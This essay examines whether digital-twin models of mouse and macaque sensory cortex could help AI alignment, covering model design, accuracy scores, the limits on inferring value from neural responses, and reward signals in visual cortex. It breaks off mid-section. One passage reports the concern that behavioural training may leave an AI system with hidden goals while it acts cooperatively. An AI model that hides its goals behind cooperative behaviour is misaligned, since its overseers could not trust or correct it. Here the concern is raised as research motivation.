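# Do models of sensory cortex tell us anything about motivation or values?

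## What models of sensory cortex are and what the objection says

Sensory cortex is the part of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, that processes sight, sound, touch and the other senses. Neuroscientists can now build neural networks, called digital twins, that predict how individual cells in sensory cortex will respond to a picture, a film or a sound. Most twins so far model the visual cortex of mice and macaque monkeys. Scientists usually use them for basic research, because they can run thousands of experiments on a twin, more than they could run on a live animal.

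Some researchers who build digital twins of the visual cortex have also proposed them as a tool for AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the harms AI can cause. Animals see reliably in conditions where artificial vision fails, so a faithful copy of the visual cortex might help engineers build more reliable machines. The objection is that much of AI safety concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value. A model of how a mouse sees appears to contain little information about how any creature comes to want things.

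The parts of this objection come from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher; from Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research and Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping organization E11 Bio; and from concessions in the roadmap that proposed the twins. No single standard text sets out the whole objection. Marblestone and Payne also co-wrote the roadmap, so this is partly a disagreement about priorities among people who work together.

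### How a twin works

The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) defines a sensory digital twin as a model that learns the relationship between stimuli and neural responses. Its notation is f(i(t)) → s(t), where i(t) is the sensory input at time t and s(t) is the list of responses across the recorded neurons. A typical twin has two parts, a core and a readout. The core is a network, shared by all the neurons, that turns the stimulus into features such as edges, textures and movements. The readout uses a different set of weights for each neuron to combine those features into a prediction of that neuron's activity.

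*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, built from recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. Each mouse had its head fixed above a treadmill and watched video on a monitor 15 centimeters from its left eye, while a microscope recorded the glow of a protein that brightens when a neuron is active. The team trained the model's shared core on more than 900 minutes of pooled responses from eight of the mice, covering around 66,000 neurons in six visual areas.

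Their network adds two small modules to the usual core and readout. One uses eye tracking to work out what the screen looked like from where the mouse was looking. The other takes in running speed and pupil size, which vary with how aroused the animal is. Both feed the core, which processes the video across space and time and puts out 512 features for each position in the visual field. The readout then picks one position per neuron and computes

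r = exp(h · w + b)

where h is the list of 512 features at that position, w is the neuron's own 512 weights, b is a constant and r is the predicted activity. Training adjusts everything together to make the sum of r − y log r as small as possible over all neurons and moments, where y is the activity the microscope recorded. For any one measurement that quantity is lowest when r equals y, so the procedure pushes predictions toward recordings.

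Scoring the result takes some care. A neuron that gets the same clip twice does not respond identically both times, and no model can predict the difference. Neuroscientists therefore separate the variation that repeats with the stimulus from the noise, and score a model on the repeatable part alone. The fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE, is

FEVE = 1 − (model error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

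and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 is noise, and the model's mean squared error is 7. The model has missed 1 of the 4 units it could have predicted, so it scores 0.75.

Wang and colleagues use a related measure, the normalized correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses divided by the highest correlation the noise would allow. For mice whose data were not used to train the core, the model's median exceeded 0.65 on unseen videos after less than 30 minutes of new recordings. The team also applied the model to MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimeter of one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped their wiring, and the medians there ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Squaring a normalized correlation gives a rough upper estimate of FEVE, which puts the MICrONS figures between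 about a third and three-fifths. The model beats its best predecessor by 25 to 46 percent on that predecessor's own data, but it still doesn't capture much of what these neurons reliably do.

The objection is compatible with twins being good science about vision. After training on natural video alone, the twin predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and still images. For the neurons most sharply tuned to orientation, about 11 percent of the sample, the preferred angle in the twin differed from that in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees. A simple classifier could also use a neuron's 512 readout weights to identify which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

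For the roadmap's purposes the core is the prize, since it distills what an area does and the readouts only describe single cells. Mineault and colleagues ran simulations to see what happens when the core is wrong, and summarized them in a formula:

FEVE = R²core · σ(a log t + b log R²core + c)

Here t is recording time, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and R²core is the best score the core could support. A flawed core limits accuracy no matter how long a neuron is recorded. When they fitted curves of this kind to published data from the mouse primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision), the core improved far more slowly with data than the readouts did. They also projected that the average FEVE would reach 80 percent after 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for macaque V4, a mid-level area that responds to more complex shapes and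 textures. They acknowledge that these are best-case numbers, because the underlying studies mostly tested models on the same kind of images used to train them.

Other groups have built twins in the same way. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes a mouse V1 model with four convolutional layers and a readout for each neuron. The model was fitted only to neurons that responded reliably to repeated images, which were 14,504 of the 29,608 recorded. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports macaque twins that extend to V4, and keeps only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses correlate above 0.4, which left 84 percent of the V1 neurons and 52 percent of the V4 neurons. These filters make sense for studying vision, but they mean that a published twin describes cells that respond well to images and leaves out cells whose activity depends mostly on something else.

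The models are growing quickly and taking in more than sensory input. The title of *OmniMouse* (2026) refers to 150 billion "neural tokens", the units into which such a model divides recorded activity. Andreas Tolias, a senior member of the Wang team and another co-author of the roadmap, leads Stanford's *The Enigma Project*, which trains networks of about a billion parameters on neural activity, visual input and behavior together. Conclusions about the 2025 mouse model may not apply to these models, so assessing a proposal requires first knowing which kind of model it involves.

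### Three safety aims, and where the roadmap puts twins

Mineault and colleagues take their account of safety from a 2018 DeepMind framework with three aims. Robustness means performing well, or failing safely, on unusual or deliberately misleading input. In their example, an image classifier confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, even when their words are ambiguous or the scoring rule leaves a loophole. Assurance means being able to verify that a system works as intended. It includes interpretability, which means working out what a network computes, and why, from its internals.

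The roadmap evaluates eight proposals, and a table near its start shows which aims each would serve. The table lists sensory twins only under robustness and puts a separate proposal, to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, under specification. The roadmap therefore treats the study of what brains are trying to achieve as a different project from the study of how they see.

Their text rates twins more favorably than their table does. In a short passage, they argue that AI systems sense the world differently from people and may misread human instructions as a result. A safe AI agent would need to take a person's perspective and simulate how that person would react to a sight or sound, and good models of human sensory systems would be "a stepping stone toward safe human-AI interactions". This is a reasonable claim about specification. But their examples of what an AI might lack are causality,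 context and social norms, and a model of V1 or V4 would supply none of those. The proposal also needs a twin of a human, and they call the path from animals to humans "more speculative". Most importantly, the claim concerns whether an AI understands what someone wants, and a system could understand that perfectly and have no inclination to act on it.

*Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a column for neuroscientists in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, distinguishes AI safety from alignment. It defines safety broadly as reducing the harms that can come from AI, and alignment more narrowly as building systems consistent with human values, intentions and goals. A twin might therefore help with safety without helping with alignment. The column also lists how brains balance competing sources of reward among the aspects of cognition that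 matter for safety and that neuroscientists still understand poorly.

### Reward, value signals, motivation and values

Arguments about brains and goals easily go wrong because people use the word "value" for several different things. Suppose a hungry woman walks past a bakery. Her visual cortex responds to the shapes and colors in the window. Elsewhere in her brain, some neurons fire more strongly the better she expects the bread to taste, and they would fire less if she had just had lunch. That activity is a value signal because it tracks how good or bad an expected outcome is for her. Motivation is the set of processes that make her pursue this outcome over others, in this case by turning toward the door. If she goes in and eats, her brain generates a reward, a signal of how good the outcome was, which makes her more likely to take the same street tomorrow.

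Now suppose she is keeping a religious fast, and walks on. Her values, the lasting ends she pursues or would endorse, have overridden a strong motivation. Alignment is ultimately about values in this sense. Neuroscience tells us much more about reward and value signals, which experimenters can measure in animals, than about such values, so any argument from mice to human values has to show how the two are connected.

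The bakery also shows why a stimulus alone cannot determine what is rewarding. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes sums up the brain's reward function by saying that pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on. Hunger is a state of the body, so a hungry woman and one who has eaten can see the same window, but only the hungry one will find the bread very rewarding. Whether hunger also changes how her visual cortex responds is a question for experiment.

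Motivation also depends on learned concepts. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He thinks the shame he would feel comes largely from innate circuits that issue a negative reward. But those circuits don't encode the concepts of a scientist or admiration. Something has to connect them to concepts that the rest of the brain has learned, so the cortex has some part in forming goals.

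### The objection in four steps

Put as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an AI system is aligned depends on how its goals form.
2. In the brain, goals form largely outside the early and mid-level sensory areas.
3. A twin captures, at most, what its own region represents.
4. So a twin of those areas reveals little about how goals form, and does little for alignment.

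Marblestone and Payne defend something close to premise 1 in IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, where they ask Congress to fund complete wiring diagrams of mammal brains. Developers train today's language models partly on human ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne argue that methods that train outward behavior in this way seem to leave a system's internal drives and hidden goals untouched, much as a sociopath can act cooperatively without caring about anyone. Few alignment researchers would dispute that premise. But using it in an argument about brains also requires assuming that the brain can help explain how goals form in AI systems. Marblestone acknowledges in Asterisk that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". That would weaken the case for studying motivation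 in the brain at least as much as the case for studying vision.

Premise 2 comes mainly from Byrnes. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a 2023 post about brain wiring maps, he complains that nearly all the best neuroscientists with a knack for AI work on the cortex and a few other regions that learn. These researchers ask how reward signals update what the brain has learned. Byrnes wants to know how the brain calculates those signals, and he looks for the answer in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These small, evolutionarily old structures belong to what he calls the steering subsystem, while visual cortex belongs to the learning subsystem. He describes the post as his opinions, not a consensus. The premise includes the word "largely" because some goals, like the embarrassed scientist's, also depend on learned concepts. It covers only the areas that existing twins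 model.

Premise 3 follows almost directly from the definition of a twin. Wang and colleagues write that their model "only models parts of the mouse visual system under passive viewing conditions", and they list natural behavior and other brain regions as future work. Even a much larger model might lack motivation or values. The Stanford neuroscientist Dan Yamins, who hopes to see a digital model of the human brain, told the podcast host Nicholas Weiler in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that it "won't have a personality or anything like that". Even "at most" may credit the twins with too much. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) asks whether models of this sort capture the specific process that generates neural activity or are just one of many possible fits to it. If a twin is just one possible fit, it would predict its region well and still misdescribe how the region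 works.

The closest published statement of the conclusion is a sentence in the IFP essay, which calls existing maps of pieces of cortex "strategically insufficient" for guiding AI development because they omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. But the sentence is about wiring diagrams, so extending it to models of neural activity is an inference. It is a small one, since the MICrONS volume is such a map, covering a cubic millimeter, and Wang's team built a digital twin of it. The essay is also a pitch for funding whole-brain mapping, written by two people whose organizations develop or support that technology.

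Byrnes argues in his post that wiring data from the cortex mostly measure the parameters of a trained model and show only indirectly how the brain trained it. A twin is likewise a snapshot of a visual system that has finished most of its learning. If the argument carries over, a twin reveals little about how the visual system learns. Byrnes would count that in the twin's favor, because he fears that people will work out how the cortex learns before anyone knows how to give such a learner humane motives.

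### Replies, and how to test them

Defenders of sensory twins have three main replies. First, much the same circuit repeats across the cortex, so lessons from visual areas may hold in the areas that help represent goals. Second, robustness and interpretability make AI systems safer, whether or not they help with alignment. Third, sensory work has to come first because it builds the methods, data and models that any later study of motivation will need.

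Someone who has to judge a proposal for a sensory twin can test the argument piece by piece:

- Check what the model was trained to predict. This tests premise 3, since the training target limits what the network has any reason to capture.
- Check whether the recordings contain value signals. This also bears on premise 3: if visual neurons carry information about expected outcomes, a twin of visual cortex could pick some of it up.
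- Check where the brain computes motivation. Premise 2 stands or falls here.
- Check whether findings carry over to other brain regions, which is what the reply about repeating circuits needs.
- Check what robustness and interpretability add to safety. The reply that they are worth having in themselves leaves all three premises alone, and its strength depends on how large the benefit is.
- Check whether sensory work must come first. This tests the reply about sequence, which can grant that today's twins reveal little about goals.
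- Compare the proposal with research aimed directly at motivation. This tests how much the conclusion matters in practice, because "little" may still be worth paying for if the alternatives are slower, costlier or no more informative. It also puts pressure on the assumption behind premise 1, that brains are a useful guide to the goals of AI systems at all.

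## Check what the model was trained to predict

The training of a sensory twin never uses a measurement of whether the animal liked or feared what it saw. Simple algebra shows what the twin therefore lacks, and why more accurate predictions would not supply it.

### From responses to preferences

Write the twin as a map from a stimulus i to a list of neural responses s. For an animal to prefer one stimulus to another, some later stage in its brain has to turn s into a value v. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

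v = w · s

which multiplies each neuron's response by a weight and adds up the results. These are not the twin's readout weights. They connect the neurons to whatever part of the brain assesses outcomes, and the twin does not contain them.

Suppose a twin models two neurons, which respond (10, 2) to a food cue and (2, 10) to a predator cue. An animal with w = (1, −1) values the food cue at 10 − 2 = 8 and the predator cue at 2 − 10 = −8, so it approaches food and runs from predators. An animal with w = (−1, 1) values the food cue at −8 and the predator cue at 8, so it does the opposite. Both animals' neurons respond identically, so the same twin fits both perfectly.

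The weights could also change within a single animal. If a meal shifts the first animal's weights to (0.2, −1), the value of the food cue drops to 0, while the predator cue remains frightening, with a value of −9.6. The bakery window before and after lunch is an example of this, assuming hunger doesn't change the visual responses.

The same thing happens with more neurons and more stimuli. Take n stimuli and stack their responses as the rows of a matrix S, with one column per neuron, so that v = Sw gives the values of all the stimuli at once. Suppose the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a sum of scaled copies of the others. Then for any list of values v whatsoever, the weights

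w = Sᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹v

produce exactly that list. Independence requires at least as many neurons as stimuli, which is easy to satisfy when a twin covers thousands of cells. So even a twin with a perfect FEVE of 1 is compatible with every possible ranking of those stimuli, from best to worst or the reverse.

The proof ignores noise. Suppose two stimuli evoke responses of (10, 2) and (10, 2.1) in a pair of neurons. Weights of (32.8, −160) give the stimuli values of 8 and −8, but a random increase of 0.1 in the second neuron's response to the first stimulus would turn approach into flight. Real neurons are much noisier than that. An animal using its visual cortex alone therefore can't reliably hold opposite attitudes toward stimuli that the region barely separates. A good twin contains information about which distinctions an animal could easily act on, but not about which way the animal would act.

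Theorists have reached a similar point by studying deep linear networks, simplified neural networks that they can analyze exactly. According to *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a network's function can change entirely in its later layers while the representations in an earlier layer stay the same. The paper warns neuroscientists that one system's activity may predict another's very well even when the two do different things.

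*Learning-dependent structural plasticity of intracortical and sensory connections* also provides a fairly direct demonstration in mice, though in smell rather than vision. Researchers used light to activate cells that carry signals out of the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell. Some mice learned to associate the light with food and others with an electric shock. When later given the light alone, the food-trained mice hurried to the other side of the chamber and searched for food in about 86 percent of trials, while untrained controls crossed slowly in 18 percent. The shock-trained mice fled within about two seconds, while their controls mostly stayed put for at least 20 seconds. A marker of recent neural activity rose in one part of the olfactory tubercle, a region downstream of the bulb, after food training and in a different part after shock training. The study was small,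 with four mice in each group, but the same kind of input led to opposite behavior, as the algebra allows.

In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, researchers tagged neurons that had responded to TMT, an odor that mice avoid, in a part of the amygdala that receives smell signals. When they later switched on the tagged cells at the front of this area, mice moved away, but when they switched on the tagged cells at the back, mice approached. From responses to TMT alone, a twin would describe both sets of cells in the same way.

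### What a twin does settle

If two stimuli produce identical responses, the weighted sum w · s is the same for both, whatever the weights. The same is true of any other function of the responses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) relies on the general principle that processing a variable cannot create new information about the world. If two textures evoke identical activity in a monkey's V4, the monkey cannot come to like one and fear the other through V4 alone.

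The word "alone" matters because brains seldom route a sense through a single region. Visual signals also reach the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which could tell two pictures apart when the modeled area does not. The animal could also use a smell or sound that accompanies one of the pictures, or its memory of its own location.

A second complication is that the limit applies to the brain region itself, but proposals usually rely on the twin alone. A model as incomplete as the 2025 mouse twin may predict the same response to two stimuli when the real neurons respond to them differently, and the difference might lie in cells that nobody recorded. Anyone arguing from identical predictions needs to confirm them in the animal.

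Sensory activity can still be organized in ways that track value. *Neural manifolds for odor-driven innate and acquired appetitive preferences* reports recordings from 89 projection neurons, which relay smell signals to later stages of processing. Odors that the animals found innately appetizing drove the population's activity along similar paths, while unappetizing odors drove it into a different region of the space of possible responses. With a code like this, a very simple w could separate good from bad. But the researchers knew which group of responses was the appetizing one because they had tested the animals' behavior. The neural data could have looked identical if the preferences had been reversed.

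A twin becomes much more useful once researchers have measured some of an animal's preferences. In the two-neuron example, if the animal values the cues at 8 and −8, its weights must be (1, −1). If the twin then predicted a response of (6, 5) to a new stimulus, the weights would give that stimulus a value of 1. With thousands of neurons and only a few measured preferences, many different weights fit equally well, so the researcher has to add an assumption, such as that the weights are small. This would be a sensible way to use a twin in research on motivation, but all the information about value would come from the behavioral measurements.

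Response models are good at showing which stimuli drive a region. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model of human brain-scan responses to search for images that would most excite a chosen area. The search recovered the broad tuning already known to neuroscientists, including the fusiform face area's preference for faces. Each image excited its chosen area more than any other, except that the image for the early visual area V3 drove V4 harder. These results are good evidence about what the areas respond to, but they don't show whether a person looking at a face loves or dreads its owner.

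### Can researchers infer the objective behind the responses?

Responses in a sensory region might reveal what the region is optimized to do, even if they don't represent what the animal wants. The usual way to investigate this is to train networks on different tasks, such as naming objects or matching pictures to captions, and compare how well each network's internal features predict recorded neurons. If one task clearly produced the best predictions, it would be the leading candidate for the region's own objective. Researchers call the prediction score "brain alignment", but "brain similarity" is a safer name because the score has nothing to do with aligning an AI system's goals.

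Even if we fully identified the objective of a visual area, we still wouldn't know what the animal wants. The objective might be something like predicting the next moment of input, and two animals that share it can want quite different things. Sensory objectives are not motives, though they could matter for AI in other ways.

Mineault and colleagues ask whether this method can identify objectives that engineers could transfer to safer AI systems, and their answer is mostly discouraging. They plot results on nine visual datasets from Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings. The scores have been flat for six years, while other machine-learning benchmarks regularly saturate within a few years.

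They offer three explanations. Engineers built most of these networks for similar purposes, so the networks may be too alike for the data to favor a direction. The scores may also fail to distinguish networks that do differ. In one language study they cite, a model that predicts the next word and a model that translates German into English did equally well at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts, though the listeners spoke only English and so presumably weren't translating from German. Finally, the scores are noisy. The regression that links a network to a brain often has far more weights than observations, and seemingly harmless changes to the scoring method reorder the rankings. The roadmap calls this a "lack of identifiability".

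The roadmap dates from 2024, and later work has mostly confirmed the problem on a larger scale. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 vision networks with eight datasets from macaques and humans. They fitted brain similarity S with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where X is the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the computing power, and the other letters are constants that they estimated. As X grows the second term shrinks toward zero, so the score levels off at E. It did so for every type of recording. Networks of very different designs converged on similar scores, among them the DINO models, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with text.

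*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) cites Antonello and Huth's plausible suggestion that a network's resemblance to the brain may depend more on how general its representations are than on the particular task that produced them. If they are right, a high score for similarity to the brain is only weak evidence about the brain's task.

More hopefully, Gokce and colleagues found that further training on neural data raised scores beyond the plateau, with no sign of leveling off at current dataset sizes, and that the gains often carried over to other datasets. The gains are tiny so far. One network's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at labeling images fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The largest improvements came from fitting the final regression on more data, which suggests that a score partly measures how well the regression was fitted.

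Researchers disagree even about whether better vision makes a network more brain-like. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that networks' similarity to primate neurons rises with accuracy and then flattens, although larger networks keep becoming more similar to primates in their behavior. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of object vision, and found that the more accurate networks predicted the neurons worse. The two papers used different recordings and summarized them differently, which may account for the disagreement.

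The most difficult result for the method comes from Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They took the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and changed its weights in directions that barely affected its outputs. The altered versions gave the same top answer as the original on at least 94 percent of images. Yet the score for IT was 0.618 or 0.719, depending on the direction of the changes, a gap of 0.101. The scores of seven different architectures put through the same procedure spanned only 0.074. On images and recording sites not used to choose the weight changes, the gap shrank to 0.039, still about half the spread between architectures.

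Every version had the same architecture, training task and training data. Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for such extremes, so ordinary training may rarely produce them. But researchers rely on differences of a few hundredths to argue that one objective is more brain-like than another, and here a difference of that size appeared between versions trained on the same objective.

In an older experiment, *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) replaced the brain with an artificial network of known architecture and tested whether the standard scores could identify that architecture among several candidates. Linear regression usually could, but for several layers it gave a wrong candidate the highest score. In one case that candidate had recurrent connections and the true network did not. A second common score always ranked the right architecture first,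 though sometimes by a small margin. The simulation had no noise, and the candidates always included the correct answer, which is never guaranteed with a brain. The experiment tested architectures rather than objectives, but it's hard to see why objectives would be easier to identify.

The learning rule can also affect how closely a network matches the brain. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that training networks to label images made them less similar to early visual cortex under every learning rule it tested. Similarity fell most with backpropagation, the standard method in AI, and much less with rules closer to biology. A low score might therefore reflect the wrong objective, the wrong learning rule or both, so it does not by itself show that early visual cortex has some other objective.

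Some recent work improves the tests. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. On the ordinary scores, several networks with different training objectives effectively tied for first. Under linear regression, the best of them predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so that test could not tell them apart.

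The team then added a stricter requirement. Activity in a given area of one person's brain predicts each visual area of another person's brain with a characteristic accuracy, and this profile is stable across people. A network layer that resembles V1 should reproduce V1's profile. For most areas, this test sharply reduced the number of candidates and ruled out the V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the best ordinary scores overall. No network matched the profiles as well as other brains did. Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a predictive tool, but claims about how the brain computes need stronger evidence. A funder could apply the same distinction to twins.

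Another refinement is to restrict the regression so that only a few of a network's units can predict each neuron. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) does this because two networks can make identical predictions from information that they store in different formats. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) examines when being optimal forces a network into one arrangement. Many networks can implement the same function, but under certain constraints the pattern of similarities among their responses is unique. If cortex met conditions like these, we could infer function from responses more confidently. Mineault and colleagues would add experiments in which each new stimulus is chosen based on the last response, as well as interventions on neurons. Such interventions have already helped to trace how flies turn what they see into actions.

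These methods may eventually narrow down what visual areas are optimized for, but as of late 2026, no one has used brain similarity to single out the objective of any visual area.

### Questions about the training target

A reviewer can settle much of this from the methods section of a proposal.

- **Does the model predict anything besides neural responses?** A model that also predicts an animal's choices could pick up part of w, at least for the choices in the experiment. Feeding in running speed or pupil size is weaker, since it only helps the model predict the responses.
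- **If the proposal promises information about preferences, which measurement supplies it?** The answer should name a behavior or a neural signal with a demonstrated link to value. Higher prediction accuracy is not an answer.
- **Does any conclusion rest on two stimuli looking the same to the model?** If so, someone needs to show that the animal's neurons also respond identically, and that no other pathway separates the stimuli.
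- **If the proposal claims to recover an objective, what were the rivals?** The winner should stay ahead under a second scoring method and after retraining from a different random start. A lead of a few hundredths on one score is not enough.
- **Whose objective is it?** A visual area may be optimized to predict its input in an animal that is trying to find food, and only the second of these is a motive.

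## Check whether the recordings contain value signals

The two-neuron example assumed that an animal's visual neurons respond to a food cue the same way before and after a meal. If hunger or reward changes these responses, a twin trained on them could pick up something about what the animal wants. Experiments since 2006 show that reward does affect activity in visual cortex, so sensory cortex does more than handle perception. It's less clear whether this helps a twin capture motivation.

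Researchers who report a value signal in visual cortex may have shown that the signal is present there, that visual cortex computes it, or that it drives the animal's choices. The signal can be present in visual cortex even if another brain area computes it and the animal's choices don't depend on it. A twin could reproduce a signal that was only present in its recordings. Explaining why the animal values anything requires studying where the brain computes the signal, and only an experiment that interferes with the signal can show whether the animal acts on it.

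### Reward and licking

Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear ran the experiment that started this line of work. MIT News' *Picower research finds unexpected activity in visual cortex* (2006) describes how they implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of adult rats, and Scientific American's *Selective Vision* explains the task. Goggles flashed light into a rat's left or right eye as it approached a water tube, which it then had to lick to get a drop of water. After a left-eye flash it needed only half as many licks, so the water came sooner. At first the neurons responded only to the light. After repeated pairings of light and water, many stayed active after the light went out, until the water arrived. Shuler concluded that the neurons were responding to what the flashes "had come to mean".

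The light alone can't explain that activity. But the activity tracked when the water would come, which is different from how good it would be. A rat that had already drunk its fill might expect the water at the same moment without wanting it.

Later experiments found signals closer to value. *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes Evoke Persistent but Not Interval Timing Activity* (Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler, 2021) reports that V1 also stayed active after cues for a neutral outcome, but that this activity did not mark the time until the outcome. Training with an unpleasant outcome suppressed the lingering activity. So V1's activity after a cue depends partly on whether the outcome is good, neutral or bad. *Theta Oscillations in Visual Cortex Emerge with Experience* reports that training produced rhythms in the summed electrical activity of rat V1. These rhythms came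 to reflect the expected time of reward, and how often they appeared depended on how much reward the rat had recently received.

These experiments covered only V1. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) covers six visual areas, using 103 recording sessions from 54 mice in a public dataset. The mice watched natural images flash for a quarter of a second each, and earned water by licking soon after the image changed. Later in the session, they watched a replay of the same images with no task and no water. A neuron counted as reward-modulated if its activity around the reward was reproducible and was either higher than in both the replay and the trials where the mouse missed the change, or lower than in both. Of the 54,039 recorded units (sets of spikes that software attributes to single cells), 11,032, or about 20 percent, met these criteria.

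Most of these units fired less around reward. The share fell from 86 percent in V1 to 51 percent in the anteromedial area, at the top of the mouse's visual hierarchy. Random noise is unlikely to produce such a gradient, but it's much less clear that the gradient concerns reward. Mice had to lick to earn water, so every rewarded trial included a lick, while the missed trials and the replay had none. Neither comparison can therefore separate the effect of water from the effect of licking.

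Similarly, responses that seem to anticipate the water could also reflect the image change or the start of licking. The team sorted the responses into six typical time courses, three of which peaked between 445 and 175 milliseconds before the water. The water typically came 467 milliseconds after the image changed, so those peaks came while the mouse was seeing the change and starting to lick. Trials on which a mouse licked by mistake and got no water would be a useful comparison, although the image did not change on those trials. The study also compared only reward with no reward, so it can't show whether any neuron tracks how much a mouse wanted the water.

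The same difficulty affects the most comprehensive recordings available. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 12 laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory consortium, covering 621,733 units across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. A picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the picture to the middle. A correct turn earned water, while a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

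With other task variables held constant, only 0.5 percent of neurons distinguished a picture on the left from one on the right. That number is low partly because many neurons respond to parts of the visual field where no picture appeared. About 4 percent distinguished an upcoming left turn from a right one. The trial's outcome affected far more of the brain, and the team could use activity in nearly every region to decode whether the mouse had just succeeded or failed.

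Meshulam and colleagues are cautious about concluding from this that reward signals are almost everywhere, including in visual cortex. During rewards, activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with licking, and they suggest that movement mattered more than any abstract effect of reward. The outcomes also sounded different, since errors came with the noise burst and rewards with the click of a valve. They propose two further tests. Experimenters could stimulate dopamine neurons directly, which rewards a mouse without giving it anything to lick. Or they could let mice drink until water is worth little to them, and compare activity during the same licking movements.

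Some of the map's earliest choice signals appeared in two higher visual areas, but "choice" here means turning the wheel left or right. Every mouse worked for water, and either turn earned the same amount if it matched the picture, so the mice had no reason to prefer one side for itself. A twin that reproduced these signals would help predict which way a mouse turns the wheel, but probably not what it wants.

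### Why pupil size and running speed are not enough

Movements other than licking also affect sensory recordings. In most regions of the brain-wide map, the activity of more than half the neurons varied with at least one video measurement of the nose, paws, tongue or pupil. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* describes earlier mouse recordings in which facial and body movements affected activity across the brain, and similar findings in worms, fish and flies. This is a good reason to feed pupil size and running speed into a twin, as Wang and colleagues did, because a twin without them would treat a large source of variation as noise.

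But these inputs mostly measure how aroused the animal is. Write the twin as

r = f(i, a)

where i is the video, a stands for pupil size and running speed, and r is the predicted response. Suppose a hungry mouse and a fed mouse stand still and see the same picture with equally wide pupils. Then i and a are the same for both, so the twin has to predict the same response, however complicated f is. Any effect of hunger on the real neurons turns up as prediction error.

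If hungry mice usually have wider pupils, the twin could use pupil size as a stand-in for hunger. But if a loud noise widened a fed mouse's pupils, the twin would predict the responses of a hungry one. Pupil size alone also can't show whether an aroused animal wants to approach something or avoid it, because pupils can widen at the sight of food or of a predator.

*Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice* (Baruchin, Alleman and Schröder, 2023) reports recordings from a midbrain region in mice that were making visual decisions for water. In around 20 percent of the visually responsive neurons, the response to a picture depended on whether the mouse had received a reward on the previous trial. Reward mostly made the next response stronger, and neither pupil size nor movements such as licking explained the effect. This is cleaner evidence that reward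 affects these neurons than a response at the moment of drinking would be. A digital twin of this region that took pupil size as an input would still not capture this effect.

The usual accuracy scores can hide such a miss. Suppose a neuron's response to a food picture is 10 when the mouse is hungry and 6 when it is fed, and experimenters show the picture equally often in both states. A twin that always predicts 8 is off by 2 every time, which gives a mean squared error of 4. But the responses to repeated showings also have a variance of 4, which the formula for FEVE subtracts as noise. That leaves an error of 0 for this picture, even though the twin has missed the effect of hunger completely. A high FEVE is therefore no evidence that a region lacks value signals.

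### Hunger changes later stages of vision

Hunger is a better test of value than the delivery of a reward because it changes what food is worth to the animal without changing the image it sees. *Imaging the effects of hunger on the brain's response to food cues* (2016), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, describes such a test by the center's Christian Burgess, Rohan Ramesh and colleagues. They taught mice that one visual cue meant a high-calorie drink, another a bitter drink and a third nothing. They then imaged neurons in V1, the postrhinal cortex (a later stage of visual processing) and the lateral amygdala.

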